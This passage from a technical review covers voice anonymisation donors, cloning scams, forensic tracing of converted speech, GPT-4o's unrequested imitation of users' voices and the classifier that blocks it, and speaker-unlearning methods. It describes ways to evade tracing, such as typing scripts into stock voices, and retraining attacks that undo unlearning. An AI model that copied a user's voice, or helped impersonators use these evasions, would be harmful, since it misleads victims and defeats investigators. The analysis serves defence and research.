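A close resemblance therefore requires a privacy budget so large that the guarantee is almost meaningless. The researchers did not test privacy with the larger pool, though they point out that attackers were still near chance at *ε* = 50 with the original one. Resemblance also showed no clear benefit in any of the practical tasks. Word accuracy, naturalness and the recognition of intent and emotion were all about as good at small budgets, where the choice of donor was nearly random. For someone who mainly wants to stay hidden, a random donor looks like the better choice.

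### The donors have no protection

Tsaprazlis and colleagues acknowledge that donors receive no privacy guarantee and that the released voices are the donors' real voices. The method hides the speaker's identity by attaching a donor's voice to the speaker's words. If the recordings are calls about debt or illness, a listener who recognises the donor may believe that the donor made the call.

This pool probably consisted of celebrities. The researchers took it from ParaSpeechCaps, which they describe as having 594 speakers. *Scaling Rich Style-Prompted Text-to-Speech Datasets* (Diwan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ParaSpeechCaps, reports about 45,000 speakers in all, but one part has exactly 594, all of them celebrities from interview recordings in the VoxCeleb collection. Some were chosen from a ChatGPT-generated list of people with distinctive voices, others because they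 had long Wikipedia pages, and others for traits such as a lisp or a shrill voice. Distinctive voices suited the purpose of ParaSpeechCaps, which was to teach a synthesiser about styles of speech, but they make a donor easier to recognise.

Some donors' voices can also be used far more than others'. When the system drew a new donor for every recording at large budgets, it used only 18 of the 527, so a few people's voices replaced those of many unrelated speakers. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) concentrates use from the start by limiting the pool to ten audiobook readers for each combination of language and gender. Matching the donor's gender to the speaker's would break the guarantee in the November study, because the new voice would reveal the speaker's gender.

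ParaSpeechCaps supplies descriptions of voices, and the recordings it describes keep their original licences. Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026) note in *VoxTubeS* that the official VoxCeleb website no longer distributes the audio. This does not remove donors' embeddings from existing pools.

### Replacing donors with synthetic voices

Tsaprazlis and colleagues recommend synthetic voices when the donors' licence does not cover this use. This recommendation leaves out donors whose licence allows reuse but who never consented to cloning. The mechanism would work unchanged with synthetic voices, since the guarantee holds for any fixed pool chosen without reference to the people it protects. But the researchers did not test a fully synthetic pool, as their 100,000 candidates were all blends of real donors' voices.

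*Pinhole Effect on Linkability and Dispersion in Speaker Anonymization* (2025) defines a pseudo-speaker as an artificial speaker with no link to any real person. Voices blended from several real speakers meet this definition only loosely, and they tend to sound alike. In the VoxTubeS project, Zhang and colleagues gave 1,511 speakers new voices. In one version, they made each new voice by mixing the voices of four LibriSpeech readers. A measure of how many independent ways the voices varied fell from 97 to 16.5. Given 30 recordings per person, an attacker still picked the right speaker out of 1,000 in 17.5% of cases.

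A developer can also generate embeddings from scratch. *Speaker Generation* (2021) proposed sampling non-existent voices from a learned distribution as a more private alternative to cloning. A baseline system described by Tomashenko and colleagues generates an artificial embedding and checks that its cosine distance from the original speaker exceeds 0.3. This check protects the original speaker, but it would not detect a resemblance to someone else. Sampled voices can also lack variety. In *Synth2Aug* (2020), their average similarity was about 0.185 to real training voices but almost 0.5 to one another.

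Newer systems design a voice from a written description, such as "an elderly man with a low, hoarse voice who speaks slowly". *VoiceSculptor* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out attributes such as pitch, speaking rate and age, and then generate a short clip with those attributes. A second model, CosyVoice2, uses the clip as a reference recording to speak any text in that voice. On a Chinese benchmark, VoiceSculptor followed 67.6% of instructions in the designed clips and 67.3% after cloning, so cloning preserved most of the design.

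For an anonymisation pool, a developer could generate the clips once, compute their embeddings and use those in place of the donors' embeddings. Hu and colleagues report that VoiceSculptor handles elderly and child voices poorly, so the pool might lack them. Different descriptions also do not always produce different voices. In *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026), only 50 of 120 voices designed with Qwen3-TTS were distinct enough to keep. At that rate, replacing the 527 donors would take about 1,265 designs, and probably more, because distinct voices become harder to find as the pool grows.

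Designing each speaker's new voice from a description of them would defeat the anonymity guarantee, because the voice would reveal the age, gender or accent in the description. The developer has to design the pool of voices before looking at the people it will protect.

### Whether a designed voice can belong to someone

The VoiceSculptor paper states that its voices "do not represent or reproduce any specific real individual", but does not test this. The model learned from thousands of hours of real speech, some of it collected "in the wild". Replacing the donors in the pool with synthetic voices therefore leaves open whether the people in the training data agreed to the use of their speech. A generator might also reproduce one of their voices, or produce a voice that resembles someone by chance.

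*PromptSpeaker* (2023) checked for copying by generating voices from 20 descriptions and measuring their distance from the training speakers' voices. The distances were closer to those between different people than to those between two clips of one person, which suggests that the voices were mostly new. A voice that passes this check can still resemble someone outside the training data.

Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, compared 60 designed voices with about 1,100 Japanese voice actors. An encoder trained on voice actors matched 11.7% of the designed voices to a real actor, and a general English encoder matched 16.7%. The 95% intervals are wide (5–20% and 3–33%) because the sample had only 60 voices. Kato set the match threshold at the equal error rate (EER) point for real recordings, so comparing each voice with so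 many actors made some false matches inevitable.

Kato considers coincidence more likely than copying. Real recordings of 65 actors outside the 1,100 produced even more false matches: 17.5% on the specialised encoder and 48.9% on the English one. The designed voices' matches were spread over many actors, whereas a generator that had memorised a few voices would produce repeated matches to the same few actors. No designed voice matched an actor on both encoders, although a true copy should have. Kato cannot rule out copying, because the generator's developers have not disclosed its training data.

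The encoders' disagreement also makes it doubtful that people would hear these resemblances, though only a listening test could settle this. Designed voices matched the actors less often than real strangers' voices did, so even if people can hear the resemblances, using designed voices would probably not put more bystanders at risk of mistaken identity than using real donors. It would also avoid attaching a donor's own voice to someone else's words.

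Developers can reduce the remaining risk by comparing each designed voice with the training speakers and with well-known people, and discarding close matches. They cannot check it against everyone, and the people left out would mostly be those with few public recordings. Strangers are less likely to recognise these people's voices, but their family and colleagues could still be misled.

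## Impersonation, and tracing who is behind a converted voice

In October 2026, police in Florida said scammers had used AI to clone the voice of Steve Moser, of the Osceola County sheriff's office, and left a resident a voicemail. The scammers also used Moser's picture. In *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, Cole (2026) describes the voicemail as part of a spreading fraud in which callers claim someone has missed jury duty or faces arrest. Cole calls Moser the sheriff but also quotes a Sheriff Chris Blackmon, and the local news report behind the article seems to call Moser a captain.

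Cole does not report how the police established that the voice was a clone, where the scammers found recordings of Moser, or whether anyone lost money. People in Georgia and Pennsylvania received similar calls at about the same time. Some of those callers reportedly sounded like local officers, but a good mimic or chance could also explain the resemblance.

It is also unclear whether the scammers used voice conversion or direct cloning. They could have typed a script into a cloning system, converted a stock voice reading it, or read it aloud themselves and converted their own speech. The resident would have had difficulty telling these methods apart, but only the last would leave traces of a scammer's voice in the recording.

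It is often unclear how a voice was faked, even in large frauds. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about HK$200 million to scammers who had posed as the chief financial officer and other executives in a video conference. *Expose Your Disguise* attributes the deception to real-time voice conversion. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, say only that the conference was generated with the executive's voice and image. Conversion would suit a live call because the fake voice follows the scammer's own timing and emotion as they speak.

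### How well listeners recognise a clone

People often accept a clone as the person it imitates. Yang and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, who tested clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Earlier studies asked people to sort genuine recordings from fakes and mostly found an accuracy of about 73%. A 2024 meta-analysis estimated 62% for audio, though from only eight results and with a wide margin of error. Unlike someone answering the phone, people in such tests know that some of the voices are fake.

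Voice clones imitate some people better than others. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech*, 67 native speakers of Mandarin compared clones of 40 people with the original recordings. Half spoke standard Mandarin and half had a heavy regional accent. ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice each cloned every voice from about 20 seconds of audio. Listeners rated the clones of standard speakers as closer to the originals than those of accented speakers. They also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for the accented speakers, which suggests that the systems had weakened the accents.

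Speaker embeddings did not reliably show this difference. In three of five encoders, clones of accented speakers were further from the originals, but the gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for how much each person's genuine recordings varied. A relative might therefore notice a weakened accent that a speaker encoder does not detect. The experiment could not test this because it excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own dialect region.

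Knowing a voice well may not protect listeners much either. Kato describes a study by Hayashi and colleagues of 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, an online performer who appears as an animated character. The viewers heard pairs of acted voices and judged whether the same person had produced both. When one voice was the VTuber's and the other was someone else's, 56% wrongly said they were the same person. The study used one performer, one trial per condition and no clones, so it is only weak evidence of how fans or relatives would respond to a cloned voice.

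### The harms people report

Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, listed harms using three kinds of evidence. They searched two AI incident databases and records from the US Federal Trade Commission and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. After reading the 734 results, they kept 569 incidents, of which 235 affected the general public. They also collected 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports that people submitted through a website.

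Only 187 people submitted those reports, an average of almost six each. The researchers recruited partly through a voice actors' association, and 96 of the participants were voice actors. Participants could report incidents that they only suspected or feared, so the total may include events that never happened. Two researchers sorted all the material into 82 risks in six groups. Sharma and colleagues state that their list does not measure how common or severe the harms are.

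Many of the harms have little to do with money. Voice actors described people using their voices to make game characters perform in pornography. In an incident from one of the databases, harassers used ElevenLabs to imitate a voice actor in a video that combined racist language with personal details such as home addresses, and the actor deleted their account. A participant with a public role said that fake calls used to be obvious but had become convincing enough to frighten his wife several times.

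A fake can also put its victim in physical danger. In Maryland, police arrested a school's athletic director on suspicion of cloning the principal's voice to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Yang and colleagues report that the school placed the principal on leave and that he needed police protection at home because of threats.

Some impersonation is commercial. One actor said a game company cloned her voice to correct lines it would normally have paid her to re-record. Other actors have become wary of auditions and treat a request for more than 60 seconds of speech as a sign that someone is collecting voices to clone.

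The study cannot show how often voice conversion causes such harms, because its database searches used the terms "clone", "deepfake" and "generation" but not "conversion", and victims usually cannot tell which method produced a recording.

### Recovering the source speaker

If a scammer spoke into a converter, source leakage may help an investigator. *Expose Your Disguise* presents TRIDENT, a system that tries to extract the source speaker's embedding from converted speech. Ordinary speaker recognition is poor at this. With 40 possible source speakers, the ECAPA-TDNN encoder chose the right one between 2% and 11% of the time, depending on the converter, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

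TRIDENT's main network starts as a copy of ECAPA-TDNN and has two helper networks. One is trained to identify which converter produced a recording. Each converter distorts the source voice in its own way, so the main network uses information about the converter when it computes the source speaker's embedding. If the converter is unfamiliar, the helper should at least identify the most similar one from its training.

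The other helper learns to extract the target speaker, whose voice dominates the recording. It operates only during training, where it teaches the main network what to leave out. With *v* for the main network's embedding and *t* for the helper's, the training process minimises

*L* = *L*(speaker) + 0.1 × (average cos(*v*, *t*) for converted clips − average cos(*v*, *t*) for genuine clips)

The part in brackets pushes *v* and *t* apart for a converted clip, because the source and target are different people, and pulls them together for a genuine clip, because there is only one speaker. TRIDENT can therefore process a recording even when the user doesn't know whether it was converted.

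*L*(speaker) is lower when the main network places *v* close to a reference vector for the true source speaker and far from those of other speakers. To make the task harder, the calculation adds 0.2 radians to the angle between *v* and the correct reference. For example, an angle of 0.8 radians is treated as 1.0 radian, which lowers its cosine from 0.70 to 0.54. The network therefore has to place recordings of the same person closer together, which helps it separate speakers who were not in its training data.

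The developers trained TRIDENT on 9,583 speakers from LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb. They made about 600,000 converted clips with each of seven converters, more than four million in total, putting real people's voices on other people's words. The helpers raised average accuracy on the 40 test speakers from 84.8% to 91.0%. An earlier tracing system, Revelio, reached 78.9%.

### Accuracy falls as the database grows

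TRIDENT names a suspect by comparing the recovered embedding with a database of known voices. In the main tests, each person's entry was an average of three genuine recordings. The 91.0% figure comes from a database of only 40 people. The developers also tested databases of 100 people and of all 231 test speakers from LibriSpeech, VoxCeleb1 and VoxCeleb2. These larger tests used four of the seven converters, so the table gives averages for those four throughout.

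| People in the database | True source ranked first | True source in the top five | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.5% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 97.0% | 5.2% |
| 231 | 70.1% | 90.8% | 4.6% |

Random guessing among 231 people would be right 0.4% of the time, so TRIDENT recovers a lot of information about the source speaker. But its first choice was wrong in three cases out of ten, and a police or bank database could hold far more people. At the threshold that gives an equal error rate of 4.6%, a search of 10,000 innocent people would produce about 460 false matches.

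The developers also tested ranking only with the true speaker in the database. When the speaker is absent, they suggest rejecting weak matches and storing the embedding in case a suspect appears later. TRIDENT seems most useful when other evidence, such as phone records or bank transfers, has already produced a short list of suspects.

Converted speech recorded in real conditions may be harder to trace. The developers played converted speech through a loudspeaker into an iPhone and sent it over a mobile network to another phone. With 40 suspects, TRIDENT ranked the right person first 79.1% of the time, compared with 90.2% over the internet service Discord at its higher quality setting. With only one genuine recording per person in the database, accuracy without the phone line was 79.8%. Most tests used clips trimmed or padded to 20 seconds. One-second clips were too short, and results became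 usable at about five seconds. The developers trained TRIDENT only on English, and its accuracy dropped noticeably on Chinese.

Unfamiliar converters are another difficulty. When the developers trained TRIDENT on five converters and tested it on four others, it ranked the right person first 71.5% of the time, again with only 40 suspects. The experiments did not include Seed-VC or OpenVoice, so they are weak evidence of how well TRIDENT would work on the converters a scammer might choose in 2026.

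The obvious ways of evading TRIDENT were less effective. When the developers converted speech with two different systems in turn, TRIDENT still ranked the right person first 82.3% of the time. When they converted it twice with the same system, first to a random voice and then to the final target, it did so 89.0% of the time. Heavy background noise reduced TRIDENT's accuracy but also made the speech sound unnatural, and 30 listeners rated its naturalness 1.81 out of 5 on average.

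The same search could expose a whistleblower who had converted their voice to stay anonymous. It also requires a collection of voices from people not suspected of anything. The developers consider such a collection realistic because social media companies, banks and prisons already collect voices in large numbers.

### Why the source voice leaks through

A converter usually learns by reconstructing recordings of one person at a time. Reconstruction is easier if the content features still contain that person's timbre, so ordinary training doesn't discourage the converter from using that timbre. When a user later supplies a different reference speaker, the timbre left in the content features is the source speaker's, not the reference speaker's.

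*SemAlignVC* (Mehta, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information about the speaker common features contain by training a simple classifier to identify the speaker from them. The classifier was right 96.7% of the time with tokens from EnCodec, an audio compression system, 71.7% with tokens from HuBERT, and 82.1% with the paper's own tokens.

They then tried to remove the timbre much as OpenVoice does, by training the audio features to match features computed from the transcript alone. They used vectors from BERT, a language model trained only on text, instead of phonetic symbols. After this training, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2.84%.

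Training the features to predict the transcript had not been enough on its own. The researchers suspect this was because the usual method lets a network output blanks between symbols, and the blanks can still carry traces of the voice. They also prevented the later stages of the converter from influencing the content features during training, because that influence would have led the features to keep some timbre.

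The cleaner features seem to have helped only modestly. On a five-point scale, listeners rated SemAlignVC's output 3.29 for similarity to the reference speaker, compared with 3.16 for HierSpeech++ and 2.77 for kNN-VC. The margins of error for the first two overlap. SemAlignVC had a word error rate of 12.31%, compared with 8.24% for HierSpeech++ and 6.77% for the unconverted recordings. Mehta and colleagues suspect that BERT contributed to the errors, because a speech synthesiser they had trained on its vectors sometimes replaced a word with a synonym.

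The 2.84% figure describes features inside the converter, not the finished audio. The converter also receives the source speaker's pitch and loudness contours, with each recording's average removed. These contours preserve the speaker's intonation, which may help identify the speaker. Mehta and colleagues did not measure similarity to the source speaker or try to trace anyone from the output, so it is unknown how well TRIDENT would work against SemAlignVC.

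### When the source is a stock voice

The TRIDENT experiments converted only recordings of people. A scammer could instead type a script, have a TTS system read it in a stock voice, and convert the result into an officer's voice. The scammer never speaks, so the only source voice that can leak is the stock voice. Tracing should then lead to the stock voice, not the scammer, even with a better tracing system. This is an inference from how source leakage works.

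Identifying the stock voice could still help trace a scammer. If the voice belongs to a commercial service, the company may have kept the script and the customer's account details. But thousands of customers may use the same voice, and a scammer who runs an open-source TTS model at home leaves no such records.

Tracing a stock voice could also implicate an innocent person. Many stock voices imitate a real voice actor, and a database that contained the actor but not the stock voice might rank the actor first. A scammer could also use a clone of someone else's voice as the source to mislead anyone trying to trace it. No one has tested either possibility.

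Direct cloning involves no source speaker, so TRIDENT's developers exclude it. But an investigator may not know how a recording was made. TRIDENT was trained to return the only speaker in a genuine recording, so for a direct clone it might return the person whose voice the scammer copied.

Typing the script is therefore an easy way for a scammer to avoid being traced. It works better for voicemails than for live calls, where the victim would have to wait while the scammer typed each reply.

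### Matching a clone to the person it imitates

A victim of cloning usually wants to show that a recording imitates their voice, whoever made it. Kato tested whether software could show this for Japanese voice actors, using the same collection of about 1,100 actors that the designed voices were compared against.

Kato cloned the voices of 120 of the actors with the converter Seed-VC and with Irodori-TTS, which generates cloned speech directly from text. Another set of clones imitated the 65 actors outside the collection. The software compared each clone with every actor's average embedding and counted a match when the similarity exceeded a threshold based on real recordings. In the table, an innocent actor is a clone's closest match but not the person it was meant to imitate.

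| Result | Encoder trained on voice actors | General English encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-VC clone matched the right actor | 81.8% | 68.2% |
| Seed-VC clone pointed to an innocent actor | 1.5% | 19.0% |
| Irodori-TTS clone matched the right actor | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Irodori-TTS clone pointed to an innocent actor | 4.7% | 17.6% |
| Seed-VC clone of an outsider pointed to an innocent actor | 13.6% | 54.4% |
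| Irodori-TTS clone of an outsider pointed to an innocent actor | 17.9% | 46.4% |

With the general encoder, about a third of Seed-VC clones would have escaped detection, and about half of the clones of outsiders would have led to an accusation involving the wrong actor. The outsiders' real recordings produced false matches at similar rates, so the main cause is the number of similar voices in the collection. Errors should be rarer among ordinary speakers, because voice actors often sound alike and each performs in many styles.

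A stricter threshold could cut the general encoder's false accusations for Seed-VC clones from 19.0% to 0.3%, but it would also cut the share of clones matched to the right actor from 68.2% to 14.2%. The encoder trained on voice actors matched 57.1% to the right actor with almost no false accusations.

The missed clones still carried the actor's identity. For 96–99% of clones, the most similar other clone was of the same actor. But clones as a group differed from real recordings, and a simple classifier could separate the two with 73–86% accuracy. A threshold based on real recordings is therefore too strict for many clones.

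All the Seed-VC clones used source speech from one person, so Kato also checked whether source leakage explained the false accusations, and found that it did not. With the general encoder, 6 of the 129 false accusations involved one of the 50 actors most similar to that person, about as many as chance would produce, and with the other encoder, none did.

The general encoder misidentified 24.5% of real recordings by female actors, compared with 6.3% of those by male actors. The encoder trained on voice actors showed no such gap, but its training data was taken from commercial visual novels, a type of video game, without the actors' consent. Kato recommends building a replacement from recordings by actors who have consented. Kato also cloned actors' voices without their consent, but did not release the clones.

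Kato works independently but declares paid engineering work for a company with text-to-speech products, and states that the company had no part in the study. The conclusion that similarity is weak evidence of cloning could help such a company in a dispute with an actor, so a replication by someone without that interest would be valuable. Not all the results favour the industry, since they also show that many real clones would go undetected. Kato concludes that such software can flag recordings for human review but should not trigger removals or penalties by itself.

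### A voice is not a fingerprint

Yang and colleagues object to the word "voiceprint" because it suggests that every person has a unique, stable vocal mark. A voice changes with emotion, tiredness, illness, age and audience. In her Christmas broadcasts, for example, Queen Elizabeth II's vowels changed substantially between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Different people can also sound alike.

The history of forensic voice comparison is a good reason for caution. In 1962, Lawrence Kersta reported that examiners could identify speakers from printed spectrograms with 99.65% accuracy, under easy conditions and with a fixed list of candidates. In a larger study ten years later, under conditions closer to real cases, examiners wrongly matched different speakers about 6% of the time and wrongly ruled out the right speaker about 13% of the time. TRIDENT's accuracy also falls under more realistic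 conditions.

The argument does not show that voices are useless as evidence, or even that two people ever have identical voices. It shows that accurate recognition in a test does not prove uniqueness. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(evidence if the speakers are the same) / Pr(evidence if they are different)

Suppose the similarity between a recovered source voice and a suspect's voice has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the suspect and one other person were equally likely to be the source beforehand, the probability that it was the suspect becomes 99%. If the suspect was one of 10,000 equally likely people, it becomes only about 1%. The same match can therefore leave much more doubt about someone the police found by searching a database than about someone they already suspected.

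A voice may also closely match a person's because it was cloned. If an analyst compared the Florida voicemail only with Moser and other human speakers, the result might strongly favour Moser, because the scammers wanted the voice to sound like his. Yang and colleagues therefore want analysts to consider artificial generation as well. They cite a 2025 study by Yang and others that compared individual speech sounds in genuine and cloned recordings of the same people. The differences between genuine and cloned speech varied from person to person, so an analyst might need both real recordings and test clones of the person whose voice is in dispute.

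## Preventing a model from copying a voice: GPT-4o and speaker unlearning

Tracing a clone helps only after someone has misused a voice. Developers can also try to stop a model from producing the voice at all. They can limit the model to a short list of approved voices, or let it copy most voices but block those of people who object.

### GPT-4o's unrequested imitations

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, used a single neural network for text, images and sound, so it could answer a spoken question aloud without a separate speech recogniser or TTS system. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that in rare cases during testing, the model had unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The web version of the card includes a recording of one case, in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the tester's.

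OpenAI did not explain the cause, but it may lie in how GPT-4o gets its voice. Before the conversation starts, the model receives a system message containing a sample of the approved voice. OpenAI trained the model to answer in that voice, so the sample works as a reference recording. The user's speech enters the same context, which gives the model a second, more recent voice it could copy. If the model loses track of whose turn it is, it may continue the user's speech instead of replying. PersonaPlex, the voice agent that took over one side of recorded conversations, would probably have copied a voice in the same way.

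OpenAI responded by allowing only stock voices that it had created with voice actors. It trained the model on example answers in those voices and added a separate classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking. If the voice does not match the chosen stock voice, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every deviation, a recall of 1.0. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The test material included other stock voices, recordings of people, and clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. OpenAI counted only "meaningful deviations" and did not define them, so the recall figure may not cover brief or partial imitations.

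The precision figures depend on how many of the test conversations contained a deviation, so they don't show how often the classifier interrupted normal conversations. If half of the test conversations contained one, a precision of 0.96 means that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the normal ones. At that rate, almost all the conversations it stopped in real use would be normal, because deviations are rare. OpenAI did not publish the proportion of test conversations that contained a deviation, but it acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary.

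This safeguard requires no information about the people it protects, because the classifier only has to recognise the approved voices. It therefore works equally well for any number of users, but none of them can choose any other voice.

Approved voices can themselves be clones. The software developer Willison (2024) notes that OpenAI made each of the six stock voices in its 2023 text-to-speech service from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. That service used a different model from GPT-4o, but the same principle applies, since the actors had agreed to supply the voices and the users had not.

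### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI continued to rely on stock voices in 2025. In March, it introduced a text-to-speech model limited to artificial stock voices and monitored the output to check that it matched them. In August, the company said it used stock voices in its Realtime API to prevent deliberate impersonation, according to a copy of the announcement on the website TheJoAI.

The 2026 documents contain less about accidental imitation. OpenAI introduced GPT-Realtime-2 that May in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). The announcement's safety section mentions classifiers that can stop a conversation over harmful content, but it does not mention imitation of the user.

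GPT-Live, released in July, listens while it speaks, so it receives the user's voice almost continuously. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers turned off the system-level safeguards and tried to make the models impersonate people, but the models still complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation. This suggests that the models' own training prevented imitation without help from a classifier. However, the card does not give the number of attempts or any accuracy figures, and it does not discuss unintentional imitation separately.

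OpenAI has begun to sell the ability that it blocked in GPT-4o. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices in December 2025. By October 2026, eligible customers could upload a short recording for GPT-Live to copy, including the speaker's pauses and habits. OpenAI no longer decides in advance which voices its models can use for these customers, so it relies mainly on a consent check to protect other people from having their voices copied.

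### Training a model to forget a voice

In speaker unlearning, the developer changes a cloning model so that it can no longer reproduce certain people's voices but can still copy everyone else's, which is the opposite of allowing only a list of approved voices.

Deleting people's recordings from the training data and retraining the model barely reduces its ability to copy their voices. When Kim and colleagues did this for ten people in Voicebox's training data, the clones' similarity to those people fell only from 0.708 to 0.687, because the model had learned to copy even voices absent from its training data.

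They therefore trained Voicebox to respond to the ten people's clips with other voices. Voicebox can generate speech from text alone, in which case the random noise it starts from determines the voice. For each training example, the original model speaks a sentence without a reference clip, producing a random voice. A copy of the model receives the same sentence together with a clip of a person it should forget, and the training penalises any difference between its output and the random voice. For everyone else, the copy continues its ordinary training on real recordings. The total penalty is

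*L* = 0.2 × *L*(others) + 0.8 × *L*(forgotten)

The replacement voice has to vary. If the model always raised the pitch by the same amount, for example, a user could lower it by that amount to recover the original voice.

Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler method that used real recordings of other people as targets. Two people never say a sentence with exactly the same timing, so the researchers had to join each target to the end of the clip of the person the model was meant to forget. This gave the model less natural training data.

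| Version of Voicebox | Similarity to forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | WER, forgotten speakers | WER, other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten people | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Trained on joined recordings | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Trained on random generated voices | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

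A similarity of 0.169 is typical of two different people on this encoder. Listeners' average rating for similarity to the forgotten speakers also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28 out of 5. They rated the quality of these clips 0.45 points lower than before on a scale from −3 to 3, but noticed almost no loss of quality for other speakers.

The method had little effect on the cloning of people who sound like a forgotten speaker. For reference clips with a similarity above 0.40 to one of the ten forgotten speakers, the clones' average similarity to the clip fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. The researchers still see an ethical problem, since protecting one person could in principle prevent someone with a similar voice from using the technology.

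### What unlearning asks of the person it protects

Kim and colleagues used an average of 15 minutes of speech from each person for the unlearning and kept another five for testing. A person who wants protection from cloning must therefore give the developer far more audio than the three seconds Voicebox needs to clone a voice.

The training was also long, at 145,000 steps compared with 500,000 for the original model. A shorter run of 10,000 steps, on a version of Voicebox trained on a different collection, reduced similarity to ten forgotten speakers from 0.503 to 0.184, but it also reduced similarity to other speakers from 0.610 to 0.548, a larger loss than in the main experiment.

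Most people who object to cloning will not know whether their voice was in the training data. In a test with one person whose voice was not in the data, similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186, so the method can also protect people it was not trained on.

The researchers then tried to reverse the unlearning by retraining the model on the forgotten speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per person, similarity to those speakers rose to 0.735, but similarity to other people dropped to 0.303. The result was in effect a model for ten particular voices, which an attacker could also have built with an ordinary TTS system. With one minute per person, the attack failed, and similarity to the forgotten speakers was only 0.162. Unlearning is therefore fairly robust against a scammer who has only a short clip and no other cloning software.

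A user who runs the model can also weaken the protection slightly by turning off guidance, a generation setting that strengthens the effect of the text and reference clip. Guidance was on in the main tests, and turning it off raised similarity to the forgotten speakers from 0.169 to 0.265, still far below the original 0.708.

### Weaker results on other models

Two other research groups have applied Kim and colleagues' method to different cloning models, with much less success. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) used it on F5-TTS in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*. After 430 hours of training on two GPUs, the model's similarity to the ten speakers it was meant to forget had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510. Its similarity to other speakers fell almost as much, from 0.678 to 0.549.

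Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, adapted it to StyleTTS2. For one forgotten speaker, similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.77. The encoder used to measure similarity gives high scores even to different people. Clones made from someone else's clip scored about 0.63, so the method removed less than half of the similarity above that baseline.

Both groups used the method mainly as a comparison for their own proposals, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did. The models also work differently, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues changed only the part of StyleTTS2 that generates a representation of the speaking style. Still, the near-complete forgetting in Voicebox does not seem to carry over easily to other systems.

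Lertpetchpun and colleagues call their task speaker poisoning because they deliberately train the model to fail on certain inputs. Their main method gives StyleTTS2 a clip of a forgotten person but sets the style representation of someone else as the target. The target comes directly from a recording, not from the original model's output, which they found gave better results. A second version adds a penalty for staying too close to the forgotten voice:

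*L*(penalty) = max(0, |*z* − *t*|² − |*z* − *n*|² + 0.3)

Here *z* is the representation the model generates, *t* is the target, and *n* comes from a forgotten speaker. The penalty is zero only when *z* is closer to *t* than to *n* by a sufficient margin.

The researchers tested both versions on forgetting the voices of 1, 15 and 100 people. The original model's speech had a similarity of 0.88 to these people's voices and 0.87 to other people's.

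| People to forget | Extra penalty | Similarity to forgotten speakers | Similarity to other speakers | WER, forgotten speakers | Predicted naturalness, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.77 | 0.88 | 3.00% | 4.29 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.87 | 7.86% | 3.38 |
| 15 | No | 0.74 | 0.87 | 2.85% | 4.30 |
| 15 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.85 | 3.94% | 4.01 |
| 100 | No | 0.81 | 0.83 | 2.91% | 4.28 |
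| 100 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.78 | 5.25% | 3.74 |

The extra penalty was very effective when the model had to forget one person, but it damaged the speech. Poor speech from a forgotten person's clip may not matter much, since nobody is supposed to clone that person. But when the model had to forget 100 people, the penalty also made clones of everyone else less accurate.

Without the penalty, the model treated the 100 forgotten speakers almost like any others. When a random clone of a forgotten speaker was compared with a random clone of another speaker, the second was closer to its reference clip only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers suggest that when many people are to be forgotten, their voices overlap in the model's internal space, so moving away from one moves towards another. A popular service could receive far more than 100 requests to be forgotten.

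### Checking that the new voice belongs to no other forgotten speaker

A model that forgets both Anna and Ben should not respond to Anna's clip in Ben's voice. Comparing the output only with Anna would miss this mistake, so Lertpetchpun and colleagues also compare it with everyone else on the list. For each output *u* made from a clip of person *i*, they find the highest similarity to the average embedding *e*(*j*) of any other forgotten person:

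*M*(*u*) = max cos(*u*, *e*(*j*)), for all *j* ≠ *i*

They then average *M* over all the outputs. The average was 0.91 for every version of the training with 15 forgotten speakers, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100. These values are above 0.86, the encoder's usual threshold for accepting two voices as the same person, so the researchers conclude that the models still leak forgotten identities.

The comparison figures make that conclusion doubtful. The unmodified model scored almost the same, 0.91 and 0.94, and so did a version that replaced each forgotten person's clip with one of someone not on the list. Voices of people unconnected to the list therefore also passed the threshold. The scores seem to reflect mainly that almost any voice resembles someone in a group of 15 or 100, at least according to this encoder. Kato's software had the same problem with its large collection of voice actors.

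The test is still a useful addition, but a score should count as leakage only if it is clearly higher than the score for unrelated voices. A listening test, which this study did not include, would also help.

### Blocking a voice without retraining

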